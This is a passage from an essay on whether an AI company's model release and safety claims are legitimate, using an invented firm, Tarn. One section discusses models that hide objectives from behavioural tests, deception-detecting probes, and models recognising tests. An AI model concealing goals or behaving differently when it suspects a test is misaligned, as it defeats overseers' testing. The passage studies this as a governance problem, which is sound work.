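Lazar replies that this argument would also excuse a wise and kindly dictator, whom people have good reason to overthrow simply for being a dictator. He adds that medicine has three features that other uses of power often lack. Researchers can use randomised trials to measure how well a treatment works, patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. He contrasts medicine with a judge's decision to keep a defendant in jail because a program predicts that the defendant would be rearrested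 if released. Nobody can check the prediction, because nobody will see what the defendant would have done.

Tarn's claim is somewhere in between. Researchers can run a trial to see whether untrained volunteers do better on a planning task with the model, but they cannot run one to see how often the model leads to a massacre. Experience is not much help either. The figures used earlier for the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack were one in 100,000 if Tarn is right and one in fifty if its filters leak. If those rates stay constant, the probability of ten years without an attack is about 99.99% if Tarn is right and about 82% if it is wrong. A decade without an attack would therefore be only slightly better evidence for Tarn's claim than the reassurance in the earlier example.

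Interests are also less closely aligned than in medicine. Tarn would suffer from a disaster, but it collects the revenue from an early launch, and much of the risk falls on people who are not its customers. So the medical example gives Tarn little support, although it suggests that a record of results that outsiders can measure would make an unexplained decision more tolerable.

### Power that companies hold

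A release is not obviously an act of governing. Tarn governs its users when its filters block their requests, and Lazar cites the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of governing on opaque grounds. But the release exposes Ana to a danger without setting any rule for her to follow. Applying the full publicity requirement to Tarn's release therefore extends Lazar's argument, and the case for doing so rests more on the stakes than on the meaning of "govern".

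Lazar's earlier draft distinguished power that people exercise in our name, on our behalf, or merely by our leave. The revision drops this distinction, but he still thinks that people who act in our name owe us their reasons, because we share responsibility for what they do. He compares a community that cannot see its agents' reasons to a person who makes every decision by horoscope. That person may choose well by luck, but someone who made the same choices and understood why they were right would be more self-determining.

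The argument about acting in our name applies better to the government agency than to Tarn. Tarn is a private company that acts at most with the public's permission, but the agency tested the model in the name of Ana and every other citizen. The agency owes them more than a statement in someone else's report that it raised no objection.

Companies often answer that their users agreed to the terms and conditions. Lazar doubts that this agreement justifies much, because refusing is hardly a reasonable alternative when it means giving up most of digital life. Users' agreement can also leave people who never agreed worse off, as when the data users share lets a company draw conclusions about others. Tarn's case is a clearer example, because Ana has never opened an account and a customer who ticks a box cannot accept a risk of mass harm on her behalf.

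Tarn might then fall back on being right, but Peter, following Estlund, asks what makes a correct person the boss. Estlund's definitions show why correctness does not answer that question. According to Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Estlund considers a state legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands "owing to the process by which they were produced", and considers it to have authority if its commands can create duties. Neither definition requires the commands to be wise. Lazar similarly allows that using power well may give someone a strong claim to authority, but says they also need a licence from the political community.

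A company cannot make up for this by improving its own procedures. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Such a board can make moderation less arbitrary, but it does not show why Meta should have so much power over public speech. In Abiri's words, "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". If Tarn set up a similar board to review its releases, Ana would learn more about how Tarn makes its decisions, but Tarn would still be making them.

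### Justifying a whole system

The Oxford political theorist Zeynep Pamuk thinks explanations often give power to the wrong people. In *Beyond Transparency*, she argues that when governments disclose the technical details of an algorithm, most citizens cannot use them. They depend on experts to interpret them, and those experts often work for the firms that built the system. She proposes a "system-level justification", in which officials explain in ordinary language what they designed the system to achieve, how well it does so, and who gains and loses from it. The public can then dispute those choices in hearings, protests, legislatures and the press.

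Pamuk's best example comes from the Covid pandemic, when Britain cancelled its A-level exams, which largely decide university places, and used an algorithm to assign grades. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. According to Pamuk, this explanation let people trace the unfair results to particular choices and the officials who made them. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

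Pamuk uses the case to argue against Lazar, whose approach she calls "forensic" because, like a court, it checks power against rules set in advance. She says the algorithm met his criteria because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by race, sex or any other legally protected category. The public still condemned it, applying a political standard of fairness that was not in any statute.

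This is only partly fair to Lazar. He wants the powerful to treat like cases alike, and not just in the categories the law protects. He could object that two equally good students were alike in every way that mattered, whatever grades their schools had produced in the past. He also treats the purpose of power as a separate question, so on his view a decision can be wrong even when the procedure is in order. But Pamuk has a point that officials could document every step of a procedure without the public learning who had lost out.

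The two are closer than their different terms suggest. A system-level justification connects results to the choices of identifiable people, so it is more than a mere justification in Lazar's sense. For Tarn, it would include how the company set its filters, since stricter filters block more honest biologists and looser ones let more attackers through. Ana could have a view on that choice without knowing any virology.

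However, the A-level students had evidence that Ana lacks, since they could compare their grades with the government's stated aims. If Tarn's filters leak, people outside the company may see no sign of it until an attack. A system-level justification would let Ana argue about Tarn's aims and who bears the risk, but she would still rely on Tarn to tell her how large the risk is.

Publishing the evidence is not always enough either. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased. Pamuk says officials still needed to explain their aims and the trade-offs they had made publicly, in a setting where the families most affected could hear them and respond.

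### Reasons in place of disclosure

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) make the best case for giving reasons without disclosing the decision process in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*. They write about perceived legitimacy, so they do not directly contradict Lazar. They describe a sketch from the British comedy show *Little Britain* in which an official types in a claimant's details, waits, and announces, "Computer says no". The claimant deserves a better answer, but showing them an unreadable algorithm would be just as absurd.

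They argue that decision-makers should usually publish their reasons, say who is responsible, and keep the deliberations fairly private. Officials who know they are being watched may avoid asking "stupid" questions or changing their minds, and publishing too many documents can make the important information hard to find. Citizens may also be disappointed to see how muddled the real process is. A short statement of reasons is easier to use, and having to write one makes officials think beforehand about what they could defend. The public can then react when something is obviously wrong instead of monitoring officials all the time.

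People can raise an alarm only about failures they can detect, and Anthropic's contractor gap was not obvious to the public or, apparently, to the company. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht would let auditors and researchers see more than the public does. That might help with failures of this kind, but it would rely on the auditors' checks rather than on the published reasons.

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht also consider window-dressing, in which officials make a decision for one reason and publish a better-sounding one. In response, they cite Daniel Naurin's research, which found that lobbyists in the European Union had to present serious arguments even in private. This offers little reassurance about Tarn, because a lobbyist has to persuade officials who can say no, whereas Tarn's directors may only have to persuade each other. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht admit that their analysis rests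 on "a considerable number of assumptions and guesses" and call for more research.

### What the experiments measured

Some of the evidence comes from experiments unrelated to AI. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2011), De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues gave people short invented scenarios in which representatives made decisions at a school. People were more willing to accept the process when they could see the reasoning behind a decision. Giving careful reasons afterwards could also raise acceptance considerably, even when the representatives had decided in private. Making the discussion itself public raised acceptance further only when it showed people arguing respectfully and rationally.

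The subject of the decision may also matter. *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (De Fine Licht, 2014) argues that transparency does less for public acceptance when a decision trades off human life or well-being. According to the public-management site Business of Government (2014), the experiment tested with 1,032 participants whether the effects of opening the whole process and of giving reasons afterwards varied by policy area. Tarn's argument weighs lives saved against lives lost, so publishing its figures might win it little acceptance, but without them Ana and Ben would have much less to argue about.

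De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht cite a 2018 study of automated decisions by Reuben Binns and colleagues, which compared styles of explanation and found that people's judgements of fairness did not vary between them. This gives reason to doubt that a better style of explanation would change many minds about a decision, though it does not show whether any explanation is better than none.

These experiments measured whether people accepted a decision or thought it fair. They did not measure warranted trust, meaning trust in decisions that deserve it. Measuring that would require giving some participants a sound decision and others an unsound one, each with its published reasons, and checking whether the first group trusted the decision more.

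Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of people accept the sound decision and 40% accept the unsound one when no reasons are given. If publishing reasons raises both figures to 60%, acceptance rises by half, but people are no better at spotting a bad decision. If another kind of disclosure raised acceptance of the sound decision to 70% and cut acceptance of the unsound one to 30%, average acceptance would be only 50%, but people would be better at telling which decision to trust. Tarn would benefit more from the first result if its model were unsafe, while Ana would benefit more from the second.

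The school experiments hint at the second result, since openness helped most when the representatives argued well. People who received only the reasons afterwards could not tell how well anyone had argued.

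## Relying on experts, and when experts cannot tell

Ana cannot judge Tarn's biology, but she often judges people whose skills she lacks. She chose a dentist and a mechanic without knowing how to fill a tooth or rebuild a gearbox. Perhaps she could decide what to believe about the model in the same way, by choosing whom to trust.

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, thinks a policy that depends on technical science can be democratically legitimate even though few citizens can assess the research. Everyone relies on other people's word all the time, and for Anderson it is enough that citizens can tell which experts to trust and whether those experts agree. Judging whether experts deserve trust, instead of judging their evidence, is called second-order assessment. Anderson sets a fairly strict standard for its feasibility, which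 is that citizens must be able to do it with a high-school education, basic web skills, and only those scholarly sources that are free online.

### What a citizen should look for

A citizen should first ask whether the people making a claim have seen the evidence and have the skill to evaluate it. Anderson ranks expertise in eight levels, from laypeople to the leaders of a field. Trust should rise most steeply over the top three levels, which are scientists who publish regularly in the field, those whose findings other specialists build on, and the field's leaders. A physicist with a doctorate therefore ranks well below a working climate scientist on questions about the climate.

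Her criteria for honesty are warning signs, because an expert's honesty is easier to doubt than to confirm. The signs include funding from someone with a stake in the conclusion, a history of faking data, cherry-picked statistics, and repeated misrepresentation of opponents.

Experts also have to be responsible, which for Anderson means answering to other researchers. They avoid this if they refuse without good reason to share data, hide their methods, go to the press before their peers, or keep repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it. In her example, a man who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man just repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he has not answered. If he had objected that two of the animals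 were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but the listener could not have faulted him for failing to answer.

Finally, the citizen should look for a consensus among trustworthy experts, using reviews of published research, surveys of specialists, and reports from bodies such as national academies. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until there is a consensus, and then to accept it even if a few scientists dissent.

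She tried these criteria on climate change, using only the first few results of a web search, mostly Wikipedia. One review of climate papers found that 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. In a survey, 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. A petition against the theory, just as easy to look up, claimed more than 31,000 signatures, but when *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher.

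Even so, the share of Americans who thought most scientists believed in global warming fell from 65% to 50% between 2006 and 2010. Anderson blames misleading news coverage, the separation of people with different politics, and the habit of trusting experts whose conclusions suit one's values. She cites an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues asked people whether authors with strong academic credentials were trustworthy experts. When the authors called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values said yes, but only 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors called it a low risk, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second said yes.

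Anderson attributes this to people's disposition rather than their ability, and wants to reform public debate so that they use the ability they have. The distinction is reasonable if the question is what people could feasibly find out, but it is less reassuring if most people cannot notice when their values determine which experts they trust.

### When experts contradict each other

Goldman (2001) is more cautious in *Experts*. He considers a novice who has to choose between two apparent experts who disagree, and whose own opinions on the subject aren't firm enough to help. Goldman suggests five sources of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records.

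Goldman calls much of what experts say to each other esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. But the novice can watch two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. The novice then has a reason to think that the first expert has good reasons, without having those reasons. Goldman admits that this method is delicate, because a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than a real expert.

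Counting experts can also mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Suppose an expert would endorse a safe model 80% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time, so that one endorsement doubles the odds that the model is safe. Ben, who started at even odds, should then be 67% confident after one endorsement. If three experts examined the model separately, and their mistakes were unrelated, their endorsements would take him to 8 to 1, or 89%. If two of them just copied the third, he should stay at 67%.

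Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are good criteria but denies that novices can apply them well enough to settle a real dispute. He expects well-prepared industry spokespeople to out-argue genuine experts who are not skilled debaters. Independence is even harder to judge, because good scientists share laboratories, rely on their co-authors' results, and take theories from neighbouring fields on trust. Only someone who knows the field can tell when this dependence has turned into groupthink. Levy concludes that the criteria mostly help people extend their trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, and that they offer little help to someone who is at a loss or already trusts the wrong people.

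He seems right about independence but is less convincing about the warning signs, since Ana can find out who paid an expert without knowing any virology. But she still has to find someone to believe, and warning signs only help her decide whom to doubt.

### The expert problem in a pandemic

Reid (2024), in *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?*, examines the problem that reliance on experts poses for theories of public justification. Suppose a government defends a law with a fact that only experts can verify, and a citizen rejects the fact. If the citizen counts as unreasonable, the theory excludes people whose only failing may be that they cannot follow graduate-level mathematics. If the citizen counts as reasonable, nearly any factual claim is open to reasonable dispute, and the theory offers little guidance on policy. Most people want experts to guide policy without having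 the last word, and Reid thinks it is hard to explain how that would work under existing theories.

Covid made the problem acute, because governments restricted people's liberties while the evidence was changing and the experts disagreed. Reid points out that Anderson's method is much easier to use on climate change, where researchers had scrutinised the main claims for far longer. Without a stable consensus, people have to rely more on credentials, and in the pandemic it was unclear whose credentials were relevant, because predicting the effect of a lockdown required knowledge of how people behave as well as how viruses spread. Even agreement about the virus would not have settled who should bear the burdens of controlling it.

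One remedy is for citizens to make some judgements about the experts' claims themselves. Melissa Lane (2013) argues for this in *When the Experts Are Uncertain* because she thinks second-order assessment is not enough. Johnny Brennan instead wants people to watch for gaps in their own knowledge and for overconfidence. Reid sees merit in both ideas but worries that few people would meet such demanding standards. Meeting them would also take much more effort for someone who grew up among people who distrust scientists.

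Lane's approach could still help Ana with parts of Tarn's report. She could ask the biologists what result would have changed their minds, and see whether they had an answer.

### Reasons that experts cannot explain to outsiders

Having to answer such questions may make experts worse at their jobs. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that experts often have good reasons that outsiders cannot follow. Experts who must justify every decision to the public will be tempted to invent simpler reasons, or to make only decisions they can easily defend. Nguyen accepts that public scrutiny exposes corruption and bias, but thinks it also suppresses skill and sensitivity that experts cannot put into plain words.

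Suppose one of Tarn's biologists watches the model correct a subtle mistake and becomes uneasy, although every score is below the company's threshold. If she has to defend her verdict to journalists, she may report the scores and keep the unease to herself. Announcing the threshold in advance could also make it easier for Tarn to ignore a warning that no test had captured.

Tarn could reduce this problem by treating approval and refusal differently. A high score would always stop the release. Experts could also stop it for reasons they could not fully explain, but they could never approve it for such reasons. Anderson's criterion avoids some of Nguyen's objection too, because it requires experts to answer to other researchers rather than to everyone, but this works only if those researchers can see what the experts saw.

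### The people behind Tarn's claim

Anderson does not discuss AI. Her criteria give quite different results for Tarn than for climate science.

| What Ana would check | Climate science | Tarn's release |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Researchers' names and publications are online | Tarn has not named its biologists |
| Honesty | Readers can often find out who funds a source | Tarn chose the panel and profits from the launch |
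| Responsibility | Researchers publish their work, and investigate and correct errors | Outsiders cannot repeat the tests, and Tarn went to the public without first making its case to other experts |
| Consensus | Reviews, surveys and national academies agree | No independent group has seen all the evidence |

Tarn could fix the first row in an afternoon by naming the panel. The conflict between the criteria is harder to fix. Ana wants experts who have seen the evidence and have no stake in the answer. Climate science has many, because researchers share so much of their data and methods. Tarn's employees and the advisers it picked have seen the most evidence about its model, while most outsiders have seen only the forty pages. If Ana discounts everyone with a stake, she excludes nearly everyone who knows much about the model. The government's testers come closest to meeting both conditions,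 but they saw only part of the evidence and gave no reasons.

It is also unclear how far AI safety experts agree in general. One way to find out would be to have experts mark the better proposal in each of many pairs of safety proposals, and then see how often other people chose the same one. Suppose they matched the experts' labels three times in four. (The figure is invented.)

Matching the labels on three quarters of the pairs would suggest some shared judgement about what makes a good proposal, since guessing would match half. But the mismatches on the remaining quarter would be a reason not to assume that the field has a settled view. The result would not show that experts disagree about whether any particular model is safe, since people who would fund different projects can still agree that a filter fails. It also would not be comparable with the 97% of climatologists, because that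 figure is the share of scientists who accept one claim, not a rate of matching across many choices, some of them close. And people who matched the labels would not necessarily be right, because the labels could be wrong.

Without a consensus among experts, Anderson would advise Ana to suspend judgement. That is sensible advice about what to believe, but Tarn will not delay the release while she waits. Her suspended judgement counts against the release if companies may release only what they have shown to be safe, but it makes no difference if they may release anything that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Virologists have no special authority to choose between those rules.

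### What the developers cannot establish either

So far, somebody has known more than Ana, and her problem was knowing whom to trust. But there are some safety claims that no expert can yet establish. In the position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026), Seth and Sankarapu argue that one of these is the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A hidden objective is an aim the model pursues that its developers did not intend and that its behaviour in tests did not reveal.

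Most safety tests are behavioural, meaning evaluators give the model tasks, or try to provoke it into misbehaving, and record what it does. Seth and Sankarapu think such tests are often enough to show that a model has some ability, or to measure bias. But behavioural tests cannot verify that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one throughout testing produces the same results as a model that has none.

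They call a safety claim fragile if either of these is true:

- an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions;
- the evidence is not of a kind that could support it.

A fragile claim may still be true. Tarn's claim about weapons is fragile because outsiders cannot repeat the tests. A claim that Tarn's model has no hidden objective would be fragile even if it published everything it had.

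Behavioural tests can still provide some evidence. If they exposed a fifth of the models with hidden objectives and never raised a false alarm, passing would multiply the odds that a model has no such objective by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Someone who was 90% confident beforehand that the model had none would become about 92% confident. But nobody knows whether the true proportion is a fifth. To measure it, researchers would need to count the models that had passed while concealing a hidden objective.

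Researchers can get a rough idea of how well they can detect hidden objectives by planting some in models and asking other people to find them. In one such exercise that Seth and Sankarapu describe, teams with tools for examining a model's internal workings did materially better than a team without access to the data. Seth and Sankarapu also cite work in which linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But methods that detect deception set up by researchers may not detect deception that arises in other ways, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not mature enough to close the gap.

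A critic could reply that regulators in aviation and medicine also rely on imperfect tests and accept a low probability of failure instead of demanding proof. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers and doctors understand their failures better, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions their products will meet. Frontier AI does not yet have such limits.

They also reviewed 21 governance instruments, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, South Korea's AI Basic Act and a Council of Europe convention. They graded each by whether independent verifiers could check the relevant claims with their current access. Only Singapore's framework received even a partial green, mainly because it is limited to claims that behavioural tests can support. Sixteen were amber, meaning that special access arrangements could partly close the gap. Three, including SB 53, were red, and one had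 no grade.

These grades are rough, because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts and read some of the most demanding claims into the laws. By their own account, SB 53 explicitly requires developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents promptly. They infer that the risk report presupposes evidence about hidden objectives. But going by their summary, a developer could apparently comply by describing its tests and admitting what they might have missed. The review is therefore better evidence that regulators lack ways to check such claims than that the law forces companies to make them.

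### Models that suspect a test

A behavioural test is more informative if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models distinguished tests from deployment. Suppose Tarn ran alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and in nearly all of them the model considered that it might be in a test.

This would not show that the model had anything to hide, or that it behaved better because of its suspicion. A cook who notices an inspector may cook exactly as before, but the inspector has seen only how the cook works under inspection, and diners want to know how the cook works on other nights. Likewise, good behaviour in Tarn's tests would be evidence about how the model behaves when it suspects a test. The results may carry over if the model is just as suspicious in ordinary use, but Tarn cannot tell from the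 tests alone whether it is.

Anderson's criteria cannot help when experts cannot tell whether a safety claim is true. Ana could find experts with excellent credentials, no stake in the release and a record of correcting their mistakes, but if they were honest, they would all agree that they did not know.

### Whether anybody has access

Peter's access constraint requires only that at least one citizen have access to what makes a decision legitimate, so one well-informed official could have satisfied it for Tarn's claim about weapons. A hidden objective in the model may keep even this requirement from being met. Suppose the release is legitimate only if the model has no such objective. If no developer, official or outside researcher can tell whether it has one, nobody has access to the fact that determines whether the release is legitimate.

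The constraint can still hold if legitimacy depends on justified beliefs instead. But Tarn's staff can justify believing only that they looked for a hidden objective in certain ways, found none, and could have missed one.

On Peter's account, cognitive authority requires a robust body of evidence, so knowing more than anyone else would not be enough to give Tarn's staff that authority. Where nobody has it, her hybrid theory holds that the decision should depend on the wills of the citizens. If her theory applies to Tarn, the experts' ignorance weakens the company's claim to decide alone.

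### Releasing a model while admitting doubt

Tarn could tell the public this. It might write, "We found no hidden objective, but our tests could have missed one. We put the chance that the model has one somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in ten." (These numbers are invented for this example.) That statement would be honest by Anderson's standards, and Ana could understand it without training.

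The statement does not yet justify a release, because it could equally well introduce a decision to wait. If a mistaken release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the odds that the model has no hidden objective must be better than 100 to 1. Tarn's range runs from 999 to 1 down to 9 to 1, so it includes odds above and below that threshold. More candor about the range will not change it, so somebody still has to decide whether to release or wait when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

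People sometimes accept risks that nobody can measure well, as when patients volunteer for early trials of new drugs. But those patients accept the risk for themselves, doctors monitor them, and the trial can stop if something goes wrong. Ana has not volunteered, and withdrawing the model would not undo harm it had already caused.

Tarn therefore needs an argument for release that does not depend on knowing whether the model has a hidden objective. It could release the model to a small group at first, and keep it away from laboratory equipment and other people's money, so that the damage would be tolerable even if the model did have one. Seth and Sankarapu see such arguments as a complement to evidence about the model itself, since they limit the risk only while the restrictions hold. Engineers do at least know how to check the restrictions, although Anthropic's contractor gap shows that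 they can miss a failure for months. An honest statement of uncertainty could help justify such a limited release, provided that someone entitled to accept the remaining risk on Ana's behalf had done so.

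## Classified evidence

Nobody may know whether Tarn's model has a hidden objective, but the officials who ran the classified test know what they found and decided not to tell Ana. That decision also needs a justification, and an agency can often publish its reasons for secrecy without revealing the classified evidence.

### Making the case for secrecy in public

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson points out that citizens cannot hold a government to account without knowing what it does, but that some policies citizens want would fail if the government disclosed them. Thompson argues that officials may keep a secret only if they have actually justified doing so in a process that is not itself secret. For example, a police force may hide the locations of its unmarked cars if the public has had a chance to argue about whether the police should use unmarked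 cars at all.

Thompson did not write about AI, but the demand applies easily to Tarn's test. The agency would have to say that it tests models in secret, which dangers it looks for, why publishing the results would do harm, and who may see them. Ana could then check whether the agency hides more than its reason justifies. If the agency worries that attackers would learn which of the model's answers to trust, it has a reason to hide the questions and answers, but not to hide which version of the model it tested, how many days the testers had, or whether the filters were on.

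The best evidence for keeping something secret may itself be secret. Ana can follow the argument that publication would help attackers, but she cannot tell how much it would help them. Officials can partly make up for this by promising to publish later, so that people can judge their decision then. That works well for troop movements, which stop being sensitive once the troops have moved, but a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous for decades, so the agency might never be able to publish the whole file.

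### Deep and shallow secrets

The legal scholar David Pozen, in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), distinguishes secrets by whether outsiders know they exist. A secret is deep if a small group of similarly placed officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something, and shallow if ordinary people know that officials are withholding something and have some idea what it is. Most secrets fall in between, and Pozen measures their depth by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they find out.

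Tarn's single sentence about the classified test made the test a fairly shallow secret. Without that sentence, Ana could not have given Tarn's claim less weight because of the missing evidence, or asked her representative to look into it. But a shallow secret can contain a deeper one. Suppose one of the testers wrote a dissent. Ana knows that the agency ran a test, but she has no idea that the dissent exists.

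Pozen's question about what sorts of people know a secret matters a good deal here. If a hundred officials have read the file but all work for the agency that wrote it, they probably share its assumptions and its interest in looking competent. Five readers drawn from the agency, a court and the opposition party might do more to make the secret shallower.

A deep secret also makes Thompson's demand hard to meet, because people can't debate a secret they don't know exists. The most officials can do is get public agreement to a general rule, such as one that allows the agency to run some tests without announcing them.

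### Who watches the people who read the file

Judges or legislators could read the file on Ana's behalf, but the political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts this kind of remedy in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). Judges seldom know enough about national security to contradict officials who say that disclosure would be harmful, so they tend to defer. Legislators can learn more, but they also have to work in secret, so the public cannot see whether they asked hard questions or used what they learned for party advantage. Adding another body to oversee the legislators would raise the same doubt about that body.

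Sagar concludes that the threat of exposure by insiders provides much of the check on officials that formal oversight cannot. He is uneasy about this because leakers choose what to reveal and may have aims of their own. On his account, an official who discloses a secret without permission should be exposing wrongdoing, have clear evidence of it, avoid disproportionate harm to public safety, reveal no more than necessary, and be willing to be named.

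Suppose one of the agency's testers found that Tarn's filters let through prompts they should have blocked, and her superiors suppressed the result. Under Sagar's conditions, she could say publicly that the test had uncovered a serious failure, but she could not publish the prompts. She would also risk her career and possibly prison. Whistleblowing is also a safeguard only against failures that someone recognises, so nobody could have reported Anthropic's contractor gap in the months before it was noticed.

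Sagar argues strongly that secret oversight cannot settle the public's doubts, but overseers need not work entirely in secret. A committee could publish how many tests it had reviewed, how often it had disagreed with the agency, and how the agency had responded. If it had reviewed forty tests and objected to none, Ana could not tell whether the tests were excellent or the committee was too deferential, but she would know to ask.

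### A lawyer who may not talk to the client

Courts have had to decide what fairness requires when one side cannot see the evidence. A 2005 British law allowed the home secretary to impose restrictions such as a long curfew on a person suspected of involvement in terrorism, without a criminal conviction. Part of the evidence for these control orders was usually secret. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, could read it and challenge it in closed hearings on the suspect's behalf. But after reading it, the advocate needed permission to discuss the case with the suspect.

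In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a suspect who has a special advocate must still learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. Lawyers call this required summary a gist. The government may keep its sources and much of its evidence secret, but the hearing is unfair if the suspect is told only in general terms what he is accused of and the secret evidence decides the case.

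The government reasonably objected that disclosure is pointless if nothing the suspect could say would make a difference. Lord Phillips replied that a court often cannot be confident of this, because a fact that looks damning may have an innocent explanation that only the suspect can supply. He also thought the public needs to see justice done rather than take it on trust. Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because the European Court of Human Rights had ruled the same way a few months earlier. He thought that court was wrong and that its ruling might destroy the system of control orders.

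A regulator could copy this procedure, although nobody designed it for AI. Before deciding on Tarn's release, the regulator could appoint a cleared virologist to argue against the release and could publish a gist like this one, which uses invented numbers: "We asked whether the model could help an untrained person grow a known pathogen. With the filters on, it gave useful help in 3 of 200 attempts. We judged this tolerable because the help covered only early steps." An outside scientist might then point out that most amateurs fail at one of those early steps.

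The advocate ensures that someone who has read the file argues against the release, and the gist gives outsiders something specific to dispute, but neither shows the public that the gist is fair. The parallel with AF is also imperfect, because a suspect knows where he was on a certain night, while Ana knows nothing about Tarn's model that the agency does not. The gist would mostly help specialists. Ana also could not claim a gist under the existing rule, which protects a person against whom the state is taking severe measures. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), which concerned an immigration officer's claim of discrimination, the British Supreme Court held that even a party to a case has no automatic right to a gist.

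### An assessment that nobody may read

For some secrets, American law instead requires the government to carry out an assessment but not to publish it. Federal agencies have to assess the environmental effects of major projects. In the 1970s, the US Navy built weapons stores in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons, but it would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to keep any there. Local groups sued, and an appeals court ordered the Navy to write a hypothetical assessment describing the effects of storing nuclear weapons at the site without revealing whether it would store any.

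The US Supreme Court reversed that order in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). It explained that an environmental assessment is meant both to make officials consider the environment before they act and to inform the public. Classification prevents only the second, so an agency may have to write an assessment that it cannot publish. But the Navy had this duty only if it was proposing to store nuclear weapons, and whether it was doing so was secret, so the Court found that the Navy's compliance with the law was "beyond judicial scrutiny".

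A similar law for AI could require the agency to write a full assessment of Tarn's model before release, including its reasons and doubts, and keep it secret. Writing down the reasons might expose a gap in them, and the document would be available to any later inquiry. But outsiders could not judge its quality, and in a case like the Navy's they could not even learn whether it existed. The second problem is easier to avoid with Tarn. Everybody knows about the test, so a court could order the agency to say whether and when it wrote the assessment.

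The appeals court's idea of a hypothetical assessment may also be worth reconsidering. The Supreme Court rejected it because no statute required one, so a legislature could still require it. The agency could publish an analysis of what would happen if a widely available model could help amateurs grow a pathogen, including how many people might try and what would stop them. Ana and Ben could debate that analysis without learning whether Tarn's model had this ability.

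### The case for war in Iraq

In 2002 and 2003, the American and British governments publicly justified their claims about Iraq's weapons at length, with official summaries of secret evidence. The British government published a dossier in September 2002 on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier also included a claim that Iraq could deploy some of these weapons within 45 minutes. In February 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that solid sources backed every statement in his speech.

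The Butler Review (2004), an official British inquiry, compared the dossier with the secret assessments behind it. In March 2002, the committee that assesses intelligence for the British government had described its intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". The dossier left out such warnings, so readers could easily have thought the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was. The review also criticised the dossier for including the 45-minute claim without explaining what sort of weapons it referred to. The original report probably concerned short-range battlefield munitions, and its source later came into doubt.

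The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004 that officials removed phrases such as "we judge" and left out dissenting views when they turned a secret assessment into a public paper. Powell's account of mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on an informant codenamed Curveball, who later admitted making the story up.

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles of banned weapons when the invasion began in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the multinational team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found some old munitions and signs that Saddam Hussein hoped to restart the programmes, but no stockpiles.

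The Butler Review found no deliberate distortion in the dossier, and concluded that its judgements went to the outer limits of the available intelligence but not beyond. This makes the case more worrying for anyone who relies on official summaries, because the dossier misled by leaving out qualifications, and a citizen checking it for lies would have found few. Brinkmann's Anthony had leaders with a good secret reason for their war, while a British soldier in 2003 had leaders who thought they had one, but to the soldiers the two situations would have looked much the same.

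Tarn's sentence that the agency "raised no objection" could have lost its qualifications in the same way. The full finding might have been that the testers had no objection after two days' work on an earlier version of the model. Having the testers approve the public wording may not help, judging by the British experience. The intelligence committee put its name to the dossier, and the Butler Review thought this led people to place more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. A better rule would require any public summary to state the testers' confidence, the main limits of the test and any dissent, in the words of the secret report wherever possible.

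### What governments have published about their AI tests

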